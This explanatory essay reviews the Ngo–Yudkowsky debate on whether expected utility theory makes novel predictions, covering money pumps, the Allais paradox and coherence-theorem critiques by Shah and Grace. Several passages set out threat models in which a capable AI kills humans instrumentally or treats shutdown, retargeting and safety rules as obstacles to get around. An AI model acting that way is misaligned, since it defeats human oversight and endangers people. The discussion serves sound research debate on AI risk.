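# What does expected utility theory predict in advance? Richard Ngo's challenge to Eliezer Yudkowsky

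## What did Ngo ask, and about which theory?

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent (a person, firm or machine) multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Economists use the theory to model how people buy, save and insure. AI safety researchers also use it as a guide to how very capable AI systems will behave, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has relied on it heavily in this way. On 14 September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him what successful predictions anyone had made with the theory.

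The two were talking in a chatroom, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. MIRI published the transcript, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, in November 2021, and the question opens section 5.3. Ngo meant it as a quick clarification before they moved on to governments, but discussing it took most of an hour.

Much of Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on expected utility theory being a good guide to future AI. He expected that any AI capable enough to save the world would, by default, come close to an expected utility maximiser. According to a reader's summary posted under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of his conversation with Ngo, such a system would consider the long-term consequences of its actions and try to steer the future consistently in some direction, and killing humans would be useful for a great many of the goals it might have.

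### The formula

For an action a with possible outcomes o, the expected utility is

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) U(o)

P(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. U is the agent's utility function, so U(o) is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. The sum runs over all the outcomes. In an example from Cold Takes' *the bayesian mindset*, a 1% chance of getting 500 dollars is worth 5 dollars, so nobody should pay 10 dollars for it.

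Yudkowsky's primer, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), illustrates the calculation with fruit. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to you, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take your apple and flip a fair coin, giving you an orange for heads or three plums for tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 1 for keeping the apple. Both outcomes are better than an apple, so you hardly need the formula. You do need it if tails gets you only one plum, which is worth less than the apple. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so you should still accept. With these prizes and a biased coin, the trade is worth making only if the probability of heads is above one third.

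The units are arbitrary. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. The theory also doesn't specify what an agent should want.

The agent need not think in such numbers, either. Yudkowsky's example is a hospital administrator who may find it taboo to put a price on a life but spends his budget to save as many lives as he can. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life, rejects every option above 600,000, and never meets one in between. An observer can describe him equally well as pricing a life at 510,000 or at 590,000, whatever he thinks he is doing. The theory therefore applies to agents who have never heard of it, which is part of its appeal to Yudkowsky and part of what makes it awkward to test.

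### Money pumps and the coherence argument

Yudkowsky expects agents to fit the formula, even machines that nobody has built, because he thinks agents who don't fit it throw away things they want.

Take someone who prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and who will pay one cent to swap a slice for one they like better. They start with mushroom. They pay a cent for pineapple, a second cent for onion, and a third for mushroom. They now hold the slice they began with and have three cents less, and nothing in their preferences stops them from going round again. A hundred rounds cost three dollars. (Yudkowsky charges only for the first swap, so his victim loses a cent per round.)

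This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less money. No utility function can represent these tastes, because it would need U(onion) > U(pineapple) > U(mushroom) > U(onion). The person has also followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, keeping the first slice, would have left them better off by their own preferences, whatever happened. Any of the six consistent rankings of three toppings would have protected them, and the argument does not favour one ranking over another.

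Yudkowsky makes the same kind of argument about probabilities. He imagines somebody who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. That person should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on heads, and 70 cents for one that returns a dollar on tails. If they buy both, they spend $1.30 for a guaranteed return of $1.

In Yudkowsky's account, these are small members of a large family of coherence theorems. Coherence here means that preferences and beliefs are consistent enough for one utility function and one set of probabilities to represent them all. According to the general argument about AI, an agent that does not act as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. A very capable agent will not follow them, at least not in ways that humans could spot, so it will look to humans like an expected utility maximiser.

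Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so a real machine will fall short of it somewhere. He answers that people would not be clever enough to see where. Other writers dispute the first step of his argument and doubt that the theorems rule out much behaviour.

### What Yudkowsky means by consequentialism

For much of the conversation Yudkowsky spoke of "consequentialism" instead of expected utility, which he considers the more precise term. By consequentialism he means choosing actions by their predicted effects, not the ethical doctrine. MIRI's index to the conversations quotes his description of a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". He thinks any action drastic enough to stop later AI systems from destroying the world would need a powerful process of this kind, which is very dangerous by default.

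Soares compared a plan to a laser aimed at a narrow, distant target. To hit the target, the plan must include ways to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it around mirrors. Humans who try to shut the AI down or change its target are like the fog and the mirrors. People would like the plan to overcome every obstacle except the ones they put there, which Soares thinks is a very unnatural thing to ask for.

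Ngo tested how much the concept covers with the example of an agent whose sense of honour leads it to turn down money. Yudkowsky saw two possibilities. Either an observer can see that honour helps the agent towards some destination, or pressure towards other final outcomes would never have produced honour. Ngo replied that people often don't see their concepts as means to anything, even though evolution gave them those concepts, and he mentioned the instinct not to kill. Yudkowsky called this a defect in people's insight into their own consequentialist structure, not a departure from it.

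Ngo then questioned whether the structure would carry over to new conditions. Evolution shaped human goal-seeking for a different environment, so he thought it should work in a new one only if people can reflect on it or the two environments are strongly similar. Yudkowsky replied, "False". He argued that the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, and that simple patterns generalise across weak similarities.

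He relies on that last belief to get from savanna primates to machines that do not exist yet. The concept that comes with it can also accommodate honour, and habits whose purpose the agent cannot see. A concept that flexible might describe something real and general, or it might be loose enough to fit whatever happens, and a reader who has only the examples cannot easily tell which.

### The precedent of recursive self-improvement

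Ngo had begun the day with a comparison to recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI able to improve its own design would become better at improving it, and so on. Yudkowsky had emphasized this idea in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and their collected exchanges include an essay by Yudkowsky titled "Recursive Self-Improvement". Ngo thought those early writings put too much weight on one powerful abstraction and too little on how messy such abstractions become when applied to the real world.

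Ngo's own summary of the conversation, *3rd discussion*, draws the parallel more closely. He wrote that for both recursive self-improvement and consequentialism, Yudkowsky argued for a dramatic jump from a low level to a high one, with little time in between for people to learn and prepare. Researchers then got powerful capabilities through deep learning, by training large neural networks with a great deal of computing power. Recursive self-improvement mattered less in reaching those capabilities than Yudkowsky had thought, and Ngo expected the same of the arguments about consequentialism.

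Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake, but not this one. He said he had always seen recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the way AI would go much further once it was good enough, not as its route to human-level generality. His mistake was to miss a duller route that came first. He compared this to a company that worries about scaling its app to a million users but fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The company fails because of hiring, not because the theory of scaling was too messy. Similarly, using 10,000 specialised chips to make progress on a problem was "just a way of getting powerful capabilities without RSI".

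The difference seemed mainly semantic to Ngo. He pointed out that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect argument once it rests on the unspoken premise that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed ("Sure"). Ngo then argued that the case that consequentialism leads to extinction needs a similar premise, and that the prospect of another surprising revolution in AI should weaken anyone's belief in it, even if nobody can say what the revolution will be. Yudkowsky answered that he had already allowed for surprises, which he called "miracles", and asked why one should occur at that particular point. He put the chance that a miracle would save humanity below 10%, largely because people seemed so unprepared to use one.

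I think it is fair to say the precedent supports less than Ngo's first statement of it and more than Yudkowsky's reply allowed.

Yudkowsky's concession means that even if an abstraction is sound, someone still has to give a reason to think that it, rather than some more mundane fact, will determine what happens. But one precedent doesn't show that expected utility theory is wrong about AI.

### The question and the argument behind it

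Just before the break, Yudkowsky had complained that most people he argues with have never discovered unexpected order, meaning a simple generalisation that correctly covers cases it did not obviously cover. He said they hear him talk about utility and take it for the kind of theory that blames capitalism for everything. After the break, Ngo asked how much predictive power expected utility theory gives if it is order of this kind. He also asked whether the predictive successes of economics were important evidence for the theory, or whether it had shown its power in some other way.

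Yudkowsky dismissed economics as far too narrow a reading of "utility" and pointed to a broader kind of evidence. Ngo then narrowed his question, asking for evidence from successful predictions that people had made using utility, rather than evidence for the abstraction in general. He summarised the question as "What novel empirical predictions does expected utility theory make?"

His reasons came out over the next half hour, a sentence or two at a time. Put in order, they make this argument:

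1. Deep theories tend to shed light in unexpected places, and to have applications that nobody had thought of beforehand.
2. Evolution is an example. Most of its predictions are not new, yet people have still derived a range of novel ones from it.
3. Yudkowsky treats expected utility theory as deep, and uses it to make strong claims about things that nobody can check yet.
4. So the theory should also tell us something significant about things that we can check.

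If nobody can name such a success, that is a reason to trust the strong claims less. Ngo said he was "pretty uncertain" whether the theory was deep or shallow. He did not say it was false.

The strength of Ngo's challenge depends on how reliably deep theories produce novel predictions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you think the theory is equally likely to be deep or shallow, and that four in five deep theories yield a striking advance success, compared with one in five shallow ones. If you look properly and find none, the probability that the theory is deep drops from 50% to 20%. But if only three in ten deep theories yield one, it drops to about 47%, so the missing predictions hardly matter. Evolution is one example that supports the higher figure. Yudkowsky doubted that it made sense to expect novel predictions from structures as simple as the one he had in mind.

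Ngo also wanted advance predictions because he thought people can easily overestimate how far existing data favour a theory that matches them "so beautifully and elegantly". He agreed that a fit to known data is important evidence, but thought falsifiable predictions were approximately the only reliable protection against this error. He said that smarter people than he and Yudkowsky had been dramatically wrong in this way, and he did not think that knowing more about cognitive biases made the two of them safe.

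His example was evolutionary psychology, which explains human behaviour by what helped our ancestors to reproduce. In some ways it clearly does explain how people behave. But many people have misapplied it or stretched it too far, and Ngo found it very difficult to judge who had done so without asking them for advance predictions. People can derive wrong conclusions even from a true theory, and if they already know the answer, they can easily adjust the derivation to fit it without noticing.

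This applies directly to Yudkowsky, whose forecast of catastrophe depends on a long chain of reasoning from premises as mild as "people want some things more than others". Ngo could accept the premises and still ask whether the forecast followed from them. He said that whether Yudkowsky had derived his predictions correctly was "the very point at hand". Yudkowsky objected that there are only two major data points on general intelligence, natural selection and humans, and that both have already been observed. Ngo thought this made the lack of successful predictions about either of them a worse omission. Humans, at least, keep doing things that nobody has recorded yet, so new predictions about them could still be tested.

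## How did Yudkowsky answer, and why was Ngo not satisfied?

### The Moon landings

Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo programme, which he considered much deeper evidence for utility than anything in economics. He said that "protein blobs" trained to run around the savanna also go to the Moon.

Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like finding food and raising children, not for building rockets. A brain that had only specialized tricks for those tasks should have been useless for building a Saturn V, so Yudkowsky infers that people have a more general ability. They predict the results of their actions and choose according to which results they prefer, whether they are hunting antelope or trying to land on the Moon.

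Ngo still wanted successful predictions, and Yudkowsky named nobody who had used the theory to predict that the descendants of hunter-gatherers would leave the planet. Ngo could also have objected that, although the Moon landings show that human problem-solving is very general, they would show this just as well if people combined their wants and expectations by a rule other than the expected utility formula.

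### Predictions that common sense made first

When Ngo pressed him, Yudkowsky conceded that the theory rarely yields novel predictions. He said this was because "shallow predictions that people made earlier" already cover all the deep ones.

He illustrated this with a short dialogue. An evolutionary psychologist predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. Simplicio, the sceptic, asks whether that means dressing up for dates, which he doesn't enjoy. The psychologist meant orgasms. Simplicio says everybody knew about those already, so the prediction is too obvious to count. Yudkowsky thinks Simplicio has missed how easily things could have been otherwise. If evolution had not shaped our minds, he argues, there would be no reason to expect organisms to want things connected with reproduction rather than things connected with rolling down hills.

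This is a good point about evidence. A fact can support a theory no matter how long people have known it, because the strength of the support depends on how much more likely the fact is if the theory is true than if it is false. Ngo accepted this, but reminded Yudkowsky that the theory of evolution has also produced novel predictions.

Yudkowsky partly agreed about evolution. He said that with a lot more work, one could derive detailed advance predictions about how strongly people want things and check them against the benefits to fitness. He thought this would never persuade someone who had overlooked the obvious evidence. But he did not describe a similar programme for expected utility, which was what Ngo was asking about.

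It is also hard to find a counterpart to the creatures that want to roll down hills. Yudkowsky said that if strong optimisation for outcomes didn't produce minds that map out possible futures and choose between them, humans would not think that way. That rules out creatures with no foresight, but still allows creatures that have foresight and preferences and combine them differently from expected utility theory, for example by ignoring any outcome with a probability below 1%. Such creatures would also fit Yudkowsky's summary of what the theory predicts about people, which is that they want some things more than others and think some possibilities are more likely than others.

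### A machine that weighs futures

Yudkowsky offered one advance prediction in the strict sense. Suppose someone trains an AI that is "otherwise a large blob of layers" until it starts solving lots of novel problems. He predicted that it would tend to give weights to aspects of outcomes and to the ways events could unfold, and multiply the two kinds of weight to decide how to share limited resources among conflicting plans.

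The multiplication gives this some content. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI can fund only one of two plans. The first has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 10 units to it, and the second has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 1. A system that multiplies probability by value will value the plans at 2 and 0.9 and fund the first, while a system that picks the plan most likely to work will fund the second. An experimenter with an independent way to measure what the system values could tell which kind it was.

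Yudkowsky added the qualifiers "by default, usually, roughly", which leave room for exceptions. Ngo had a simpler objection. He wrote, "Again, I'm asking for evidence in the form of successful predictions," and a forecast about machines that nobody had built yet was not one. His objection was fair given the question he had asked, but it passed over the only answer that later experiments could support or count against.

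Yudkowsky then returned to human behavior. He said that if somebody wants money and a new regulation blocks one way of making it, the theory predicts that they will look for a way around the regulation. He chose a case with the same structure as his fears about AI, where a capable system with a goal treats a safety measure as one more obstacle. He insisted that his forecast of catastrophe required nothing more exotic. He said the theory makes the same kind of claims about things we can't yet verify as about things we can.

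Ngo treated the example about money as a fit to previous data and replied, "Any theory can do that." Yudkowsky answered that this is true only if someone derives the predictions invalidly, and that with valid derivations some theories predict the past much better than others.

Yudkowsky and Ngo are each partly right. The claim about regulations does more than describe the past, because you could test it on a law that parliament passes next year. But anyone who knows what tax accountants do would make the same prediction without the theory, so a success would be little evidence for expected utility theory in particular.

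### Reasoning from two cases

Yudkowsky next answered that the subject doesn't allow the kind of evidence Ngo wanted. In his view, with only natural selection and humans to learn from, people could either reason as validly as possible about what each theory implies about those two cases, or profess great modesty and then make all their predictions from other theories they haven't stated.

Ngo said he could understand someone who regretted the lack of advance predictions and wished more people were working on the problem. Yudkowsky replied that he would love to have a theory with detailed predictions that experiments had confirmed, and that he would also like ten billion dollars and a drug that raises IQ by 20 points.

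Yudkowsky compared himself to a man lost in a forest. The man tries to work out which way is north, with less confidence than if he had a map, and doesn't announce that he lacks a well-tested theory of forests. Yudkowsky also mentioned superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting political events and often manage without a clearly stated theory. He said he was not ignoring the risk of bias, "just adjusting my confidence levels and proceeding". If the question were about thermodynamics, he would simply say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate.

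Ngo saw the missing predictions as a large warning sign and wasn't asking anyone to feel helpless. He thought such signs had often been valuable in the past, and that Yudkowsky was ignoring this one and denying that any exist. He also believed humanity was less lost than Yudkowsky thought, so he considered the weaknesses of whichever "forest theory" implied it was lost to be relevant.

Yudkowsky said that a detailed formal theory with a record of correct advance predictions would have given him very strong confidence. Without one, he said, he describes how things look to him and watches for a miracle. He did not quantify how much lacking such a theory lowered his confidence, and his forecasts were still bleak.

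Later that day, Ngo brought up an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on how quickly AI might take off. Yudkowsky wondered whether Ngo had thought to ask what detailed predictions the theories in that essay had made. He said much of the essay explains why nobody should expect those theories to fit even the known facts about human evolution, and he suspected that people make this sort of criticism very selectively. Ngo moved on to his closing thoughts without replying. The demand for advance predictions applies equally to the theories behind more hopeful forecasts, although someone who holds those theories tentatively has less to justify.

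### Numbers, coins and the central limit theorem

Yudkowsky also asked whether Ngo's standard made sense for structures this simple. He asked whether numbers, addition, or probability counted as deep fundamental theories. Ngo said they all did, and that all three had led to very successful novel predictions.

Yudkowsky asked for an example from probability, and Ngo offered "most applications of the central limit theorem". Roughly, the theorem is that the sum of many independent random quantities follows a bell curve, even when the individual quantities don't. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the expected number of heads is 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. So you can predict before tossing the coin that the number of heads has about a 95% chance of falling between 4,900 and 5,100.

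In that case, Yudkowsky said, he should get to claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful advance prediction, "optimal stopping and all the rest". Optimal stopping is the mathematics of when to quit searching and take what you have. In the best-known example, an employer interviews 100 candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the top candidate, the employer should reject the first 37 and then take the next one who is better than everyone so far. This method finds the top candidate about 37% of the time. Yudkowsky thought that counting such results was too easy and invalid, and that they had little to do with whether these structures appear inside an advanced AI.

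Ngo called Yudkowsky's answers "better than nothing, but still fairly unsatisfying", because he thought they concerned shallower properties of the theory. Yudkowsky made the stronger case in this exchange, because Ngo didn't explain why a theorem about sums is a deep success for probability while a theorem about stopping is a shallow one for utility.

Ngo could have pointed out that the calculation about the coins predicts what real coins will do, while the stopping rule is advice for an employer. The rule describes actual employers only if they choose well, so using it to predict behaviour requires the further claim that the agent is close to an ideal chooser, which is the claim in dispute.

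### Logical tools and empirical theories

Ngo and Yudkowsky stated their positions more clearly in the public comments after MIRI published the transcript. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a later MIRI transcript, opens with the main extracts from those comments.

Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was putting probability theory and Newtonian gravity "into the same bucket". Gravity is an empirical theory that could have been false, and it earned a great deal of trust when astronomers used it to predict the position of an unseen planet and found Neptune. Probability and arithmetic are logical tools for organising observations. Yudkowsky thought it was confused to hold them to the same standard as gravity. He imagined someone demanding proof that calculus was powerful enough to describe the planets, preferably some valuable object it had produced, instead of asking Newton how he knew that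 his calculus did describe them.

An experiment could show that a particular agent doesn't follow the expected utility formula, but it couldn't refute the formula as a piece of mathematics. Similarly, mixing a litre of water with a litre of alcohol gives slightly less than two litres, which shows that the volumes of these liquids don't add, not that one plus one is less than two. Yudkowsky said that Ngo should therefore be asking how we know that some real thing comes close to the abstraction.

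Ngo agreed to stop using the word "powerful", but said he first had to ask whether the abstraction made sense at all. He didn't have it in his head the way Yudkowsky did. When Yudkowsky told him that something was a prediction of consequentialism, Ngo felt much as he would if the financier George Soros told him it was a prediction of reflexivity, Soros's theory of how investors' beliefs and markets shape each other. He worried that such ideas, outside a few special cases, are not defined well enough to predict anything reliably.

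In another comment, Ngo said that asking how expected utility theory is wrong about AI was a little like asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, where money flows and markets can be turbulent. He admitted that the analogy was exaggerated, since he did think there was something very important in consequentialism. But he wanted Yudkowsky to explain it in a way that someone merely selling an evocative metaphor could not.

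This is why Ngo asked for advance predictions. A full explanation would have been the most reliable way to show that the concept was precise, but Yudkowsky found that very hard to give, so Ngo asked for predictions as a backup. He compared this to asking people to bet. Someone whose idea is only a metaphor can make it fit any event afterward, but will struggle to predict something surprising beforehand. Newton's use of calculus didn't need this check, because anybody could see exactly how the mathematics applied to the planets. Ngo put evolution somewhere in between, because the core idea is sound but people still get confused when they extend it to the "evolution" of cultures.

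Yudkowsky's distinction is correct, but he still needs evidence for a different claim, that powerful AI systems will come close to the abstraction. That claim is empirical, like Newton's about the planets, and successful predictions would be a natural way to support it. In his comment, Yudkowsky said this was the right question to ask but did not answer it.

### Who has to say how the theory could fail?

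Some readers thought Ngo was the one avoiding the work. The commenter dxu could not tell how Ngo thought expected utility theory would fail if Yudkowsky was wrong about it. Without knowing this, dxu did not find the question of why the theory had made so few successful predictions very compelling. It would have helped if Ngo had given examples of deep theories with unexpected applications and explained why the absence of those applications would have meant something was wrong.

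For comparison, dxu used thermodynamics, whose first law is that energy is conserved. Someone who knows only the law can imagine a universe just like ours in which energy leaks away. Someone who also knows Noether's theorem, which ties conserved quantities to symmetries in the laws of physics, can't imagine this coherently, because it would require different laws. The second law, that entropy tends to increase, similarly follows from the universe having started in a state of very low entropy with no matching constraint on its final state. A person who sees these connections is entitled to great confidence, and general warnings about human bias shouldn't reduce it. A critic has to do things "the hard way", by finding a specific way in which the theory doesn't fit the new case and showing that this undermines the conclusion.

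Ngo answered that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. If he announced a deep theory linking advanced AI to evolution, nobody should believe him until he had explained some compelling aspects of it. Otherwise they would also have to believe deep theories linking AI to capitalism and to symbolic logic. He was happy to call all of these useful lenses, but for Yudkowsky's purposes utility theory had to be "something much more fundamental", and Ngo didn't think Yudkowsky had established that.

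He also had a reason for not saying how the theory would fail. He thought the hardest part is reaching a theory definite enough to be wrong, and that most attempts to unify many fields never get there. Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, suggested that counterexamples quickly expose the bad grand theories. For the theory that AI is the next step in capitalism, his counterexample was an AI that kills everyone and so ends all competition. Ngo replied that a believer could call this one more sign of capitalism's growing destructiveness, or point out that Marx expected capitalism to destroy itself. Gloor said that people know a real counterexample when they see it, and that those with a good record should trust such intuitions. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his own, but he was asking what outside observers should believe if they don't have time to absorb those intuitions.

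Ngo seems to be right about the burden of proof, at least for those observers. The comparison with thermodynamics supports Yudkowsky less than it first appears to. Noether's theorem gives certainty about energy conservation because physicists have tested the underlying laws with great precision. Nobody has tested the corresponding premise for AI, about what kinds of mind training will produce, nearly as well. Yudkowsky himself told Ngo that he would speak quite differently if this were thermodynamics.

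The commenter adamShimi compared expected utility theory with relativity, citing Yudkowsky's old essay "Einstein's Arrogance" as an early description of this kind of theory. The essay is about Einstein's certainty that general relativity was correct, whatever astronomers saw during the 1919 eclipse. But Einstein had calculated how far the Sun would bend starlight before astronomers measured it, so his theory had the sort of success Ngo was asking for. And adamShimi sided with Ngo on the main issue, complaining that defenders of expected utility theory gave no way to show it was wrong.

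### What they wrote afterwards

Ngo had spent most of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's views, so eleven days later he wrote up his own, which MIRI published as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He began by observing that AI systems had solved several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected. This partly answers dxu's complaint. If narrow systems keep doing work that seemed to require a general planner, then a theory of general planners may be sound and still predict little about the AI that people build.

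In November 2021, Ngo said the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. Most of that shift came from arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate, not from anything about utility. He did not find Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he did not find them compelling enough to rely on so heavily. He doubted that more debate would help, and recommended instead that people try to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview until they could derive its conclusions themselves and explain them in new ways.

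Yudkowsky returned to the Moon example in his exchange with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, this time to make a point about goals. Natural selection "trained" humans to spread their genes, and in the ancestral environment their abilities and desires served that end well enough. Then they built Moon rockets without seeming to care what this did for their genes. Yudkowsky likewise expected an AI's ability to pursue outcomes to carry over to new situations much further than its agreement with what its designers wanted. He also still held that pursuing one thing for the sake of another has a simple structure, which generalises and "obeys all the coherence theorems". This explains his worry more fully, but he was again drawing a lesson from a case that everyone had already seen.

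Ngo also worked with an imprecise concept, general intelligence. When Daniel Filan asked him in 2022, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, whether he had a technical definition of it, he said no and called the term a pointer to something whose shape we roughly know. He hoped that a precise concept would come, as it had for energy, which people harnessed on a huge scale in the industrial revolution before they could define it properly. By that standard a vague abstraction can be useful, but Ngo objected to how much Yudkowsky concluded from the one he used.

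Ngo has since looked for a replacement for expected utility theory. In a 2025 essay, "Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency", he grants that expected utility maximisation works well in simple settings such as game theory. He thinks it works badly for agents that form new concepts as they learn, because it treats beliefs and goals as entirely separate. He offers a rough sketch of an alternative he calls coalitional agency, which describes an agent as a group of smaller agents that have their own goals and have found terms on which to act together.

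## Do coherence theorems rule out any behaviour?

A theory predicts something only if it rules something else out. If expected utility theory fits whatever an agent does, nobody can use it to forecast what the agent will do next. Yudkowsky relies on coherence theorems to rule out some behaviour, so the answer to Ngo's question depends partly on what those theorems exclude.

### Two choices that don't fit together

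The clearest case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is Yudkowsky's slightly adapted version of the Allais paradox, a psychology experiment. One group chooses between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and most take the certain million. A second group chooses between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and most choose the latter.

No utility function is consistent with both choices. If we set the utility of getting nothing at zero, the first choice requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first requirement.

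Yudkowsky shows how such a person could lose money. They get nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they get a certain $1 million if a switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move it to B, because they prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back. They would have been better off leaving the switch alone, whichever way the coin landed.

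Someone who makes this pair of choices could reply that they value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky grants that someone may simply value this, and that it doesn't fit the formalism, but he thinks it is a poor reason to give up a chance at another $4 million. The theory therefore rules out this pair of choices only if we have already assumed that the person cares about dollars and not about how it feels to wait for them.

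### What the theorems assume

In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". For the real argument he refers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. Many people who argue about coherence have a different result in mind, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. An agent's preferences fit the expected utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

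- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when there is some fixed chance of getting Z instead of either. The Allais choices violate this one.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

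Nothing here is about trades or losses. Showing that a capable agent will satisfy the axioms requires a further argument, which money pumps are meant to provide.

The complete class theorem does concern losses. It covers policies for acting on observations, and it derives the agent's probabilities instead of taking them as given. For example, suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 3 in rain and 2 in sunshine, going without is worth 0 and 4, and staying at home is worth 2 and 1. Staying at home is dominated, because carrying the umbrella is worth more in either weather. Carrying the umbrella is best if the probability of rain is above 40%, and going without is best if it is below 40%. So anyone who avoids the dominated policy acts like an expected utility maximiser with some belief about the weather.

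In the example, every result already has a single number attached, so the agent can compare any two of them. The theorem gives us the probabilities only if the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action. Then define

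U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A utility function can award one point for each time step in which a robot takes the action it in fact takes. A robot that twitches on the floor for 100 time steps then scores 100, the highest possible score. A simpler utility function assigns 1 to the history of the world that actually occurs and 0 to all others. Under either kind of function, the person who paid three cents to swap pizza slices in a circle also maximises utility, since they may have preferred an evening with three swaps in it.

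The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content, but most of its axioms concern lotteries, and someone who only watches an agent act in a deterministic world never sees it choose between lotteries. The observer can check only transitivity, and any behaviour satisfies that if the observer assumes the agent ranks the history that happened above all others.

Shah disputed only the inference that an agent must pursue goals because it is intelligent. He left open whether people will build goal-directed AI for other reasons.

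In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (February 2019), published more than two years before he questioned Yudkowsky, Ngo asked what the "outcomes" in the theorems are when an agent acts over time. They could be whole histories of the universe, in which case Shah is right and no behaviour is ever incoherent. Or they could be states of the world at single moments. His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller cares only about which city they are in, and could have stayed put, they have wasted $150, but if they care about histories, they may have wanted a round trip.

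Yudkowsky uses a similar trip as an example of incoherence, so he must mean something like states. Ngo knew of no theorem that requires an agent to care about states, and he thought many sensible goals aren't about states. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment might not show whether they succeeded, because the records could be lost or forged. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

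Even the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older and remember the journey. People ignore such differences, but the axioms don't require an agent to. Ngo concluded that it was better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to talk instead about "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he still endorsed the overall argument.

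So before anyone can derive a prediction, they have to describe what the agent cares about. Most theories need extra assumptions before they apply to anything, so this isn't a fatal objection, but it matters where the description comes from. Ronny Fernandez, in his *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, suggested one way to tell a useful description from a trick. Modelling the twitching robot as a maximiser means writing all the twitches into its utility function, which makes the model longer without predicting any better than a plain list of twitches. By contrast, "it wants to win" is a short description of a chess program, and you can infer a good deal about the program's next move from it. By this test, expected utility theory has content for some systems and not for others, and you find out which by examining the system.

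### Does incoherence create pressure to change?

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted Shah's construction but denied that it settles much. She argued that coherence can make some behaviour less likely even if it makes none impossible. She also argued that inventing a utility function for an agent doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on what the agent actually prefers and believes.

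Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and is weighing the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change. Grace says the agent could reform itself, its makers could fix it, or more coherent agents could outcompete it.

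She also guesses how an incoherent agent would change as it became coherent. If it treats one red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, she expects it to settle on an exchange rate of, say, twelve, not to develop an unrelated desire. It would want roughly what it wanted before and pursue it with less waste. But she doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Hundreds of thousands of years haven't been enough to stop humans making the Allais choices.

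Ngo replied in the comments on Grace's essay that nobody had explained what it would mean for a real-world agent to be a coherent expected utility maximiser, and that a stronger argument for coherence wouldn't fill this gap. Grace needed preferences that exist inside the agent, separately from its behaviour, but when she tried to define a preference she relied on the tendency to produce certain actions. Ngo compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points run out. You could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die if they take too much damage, but that doesn't tell you how many health points a person has.

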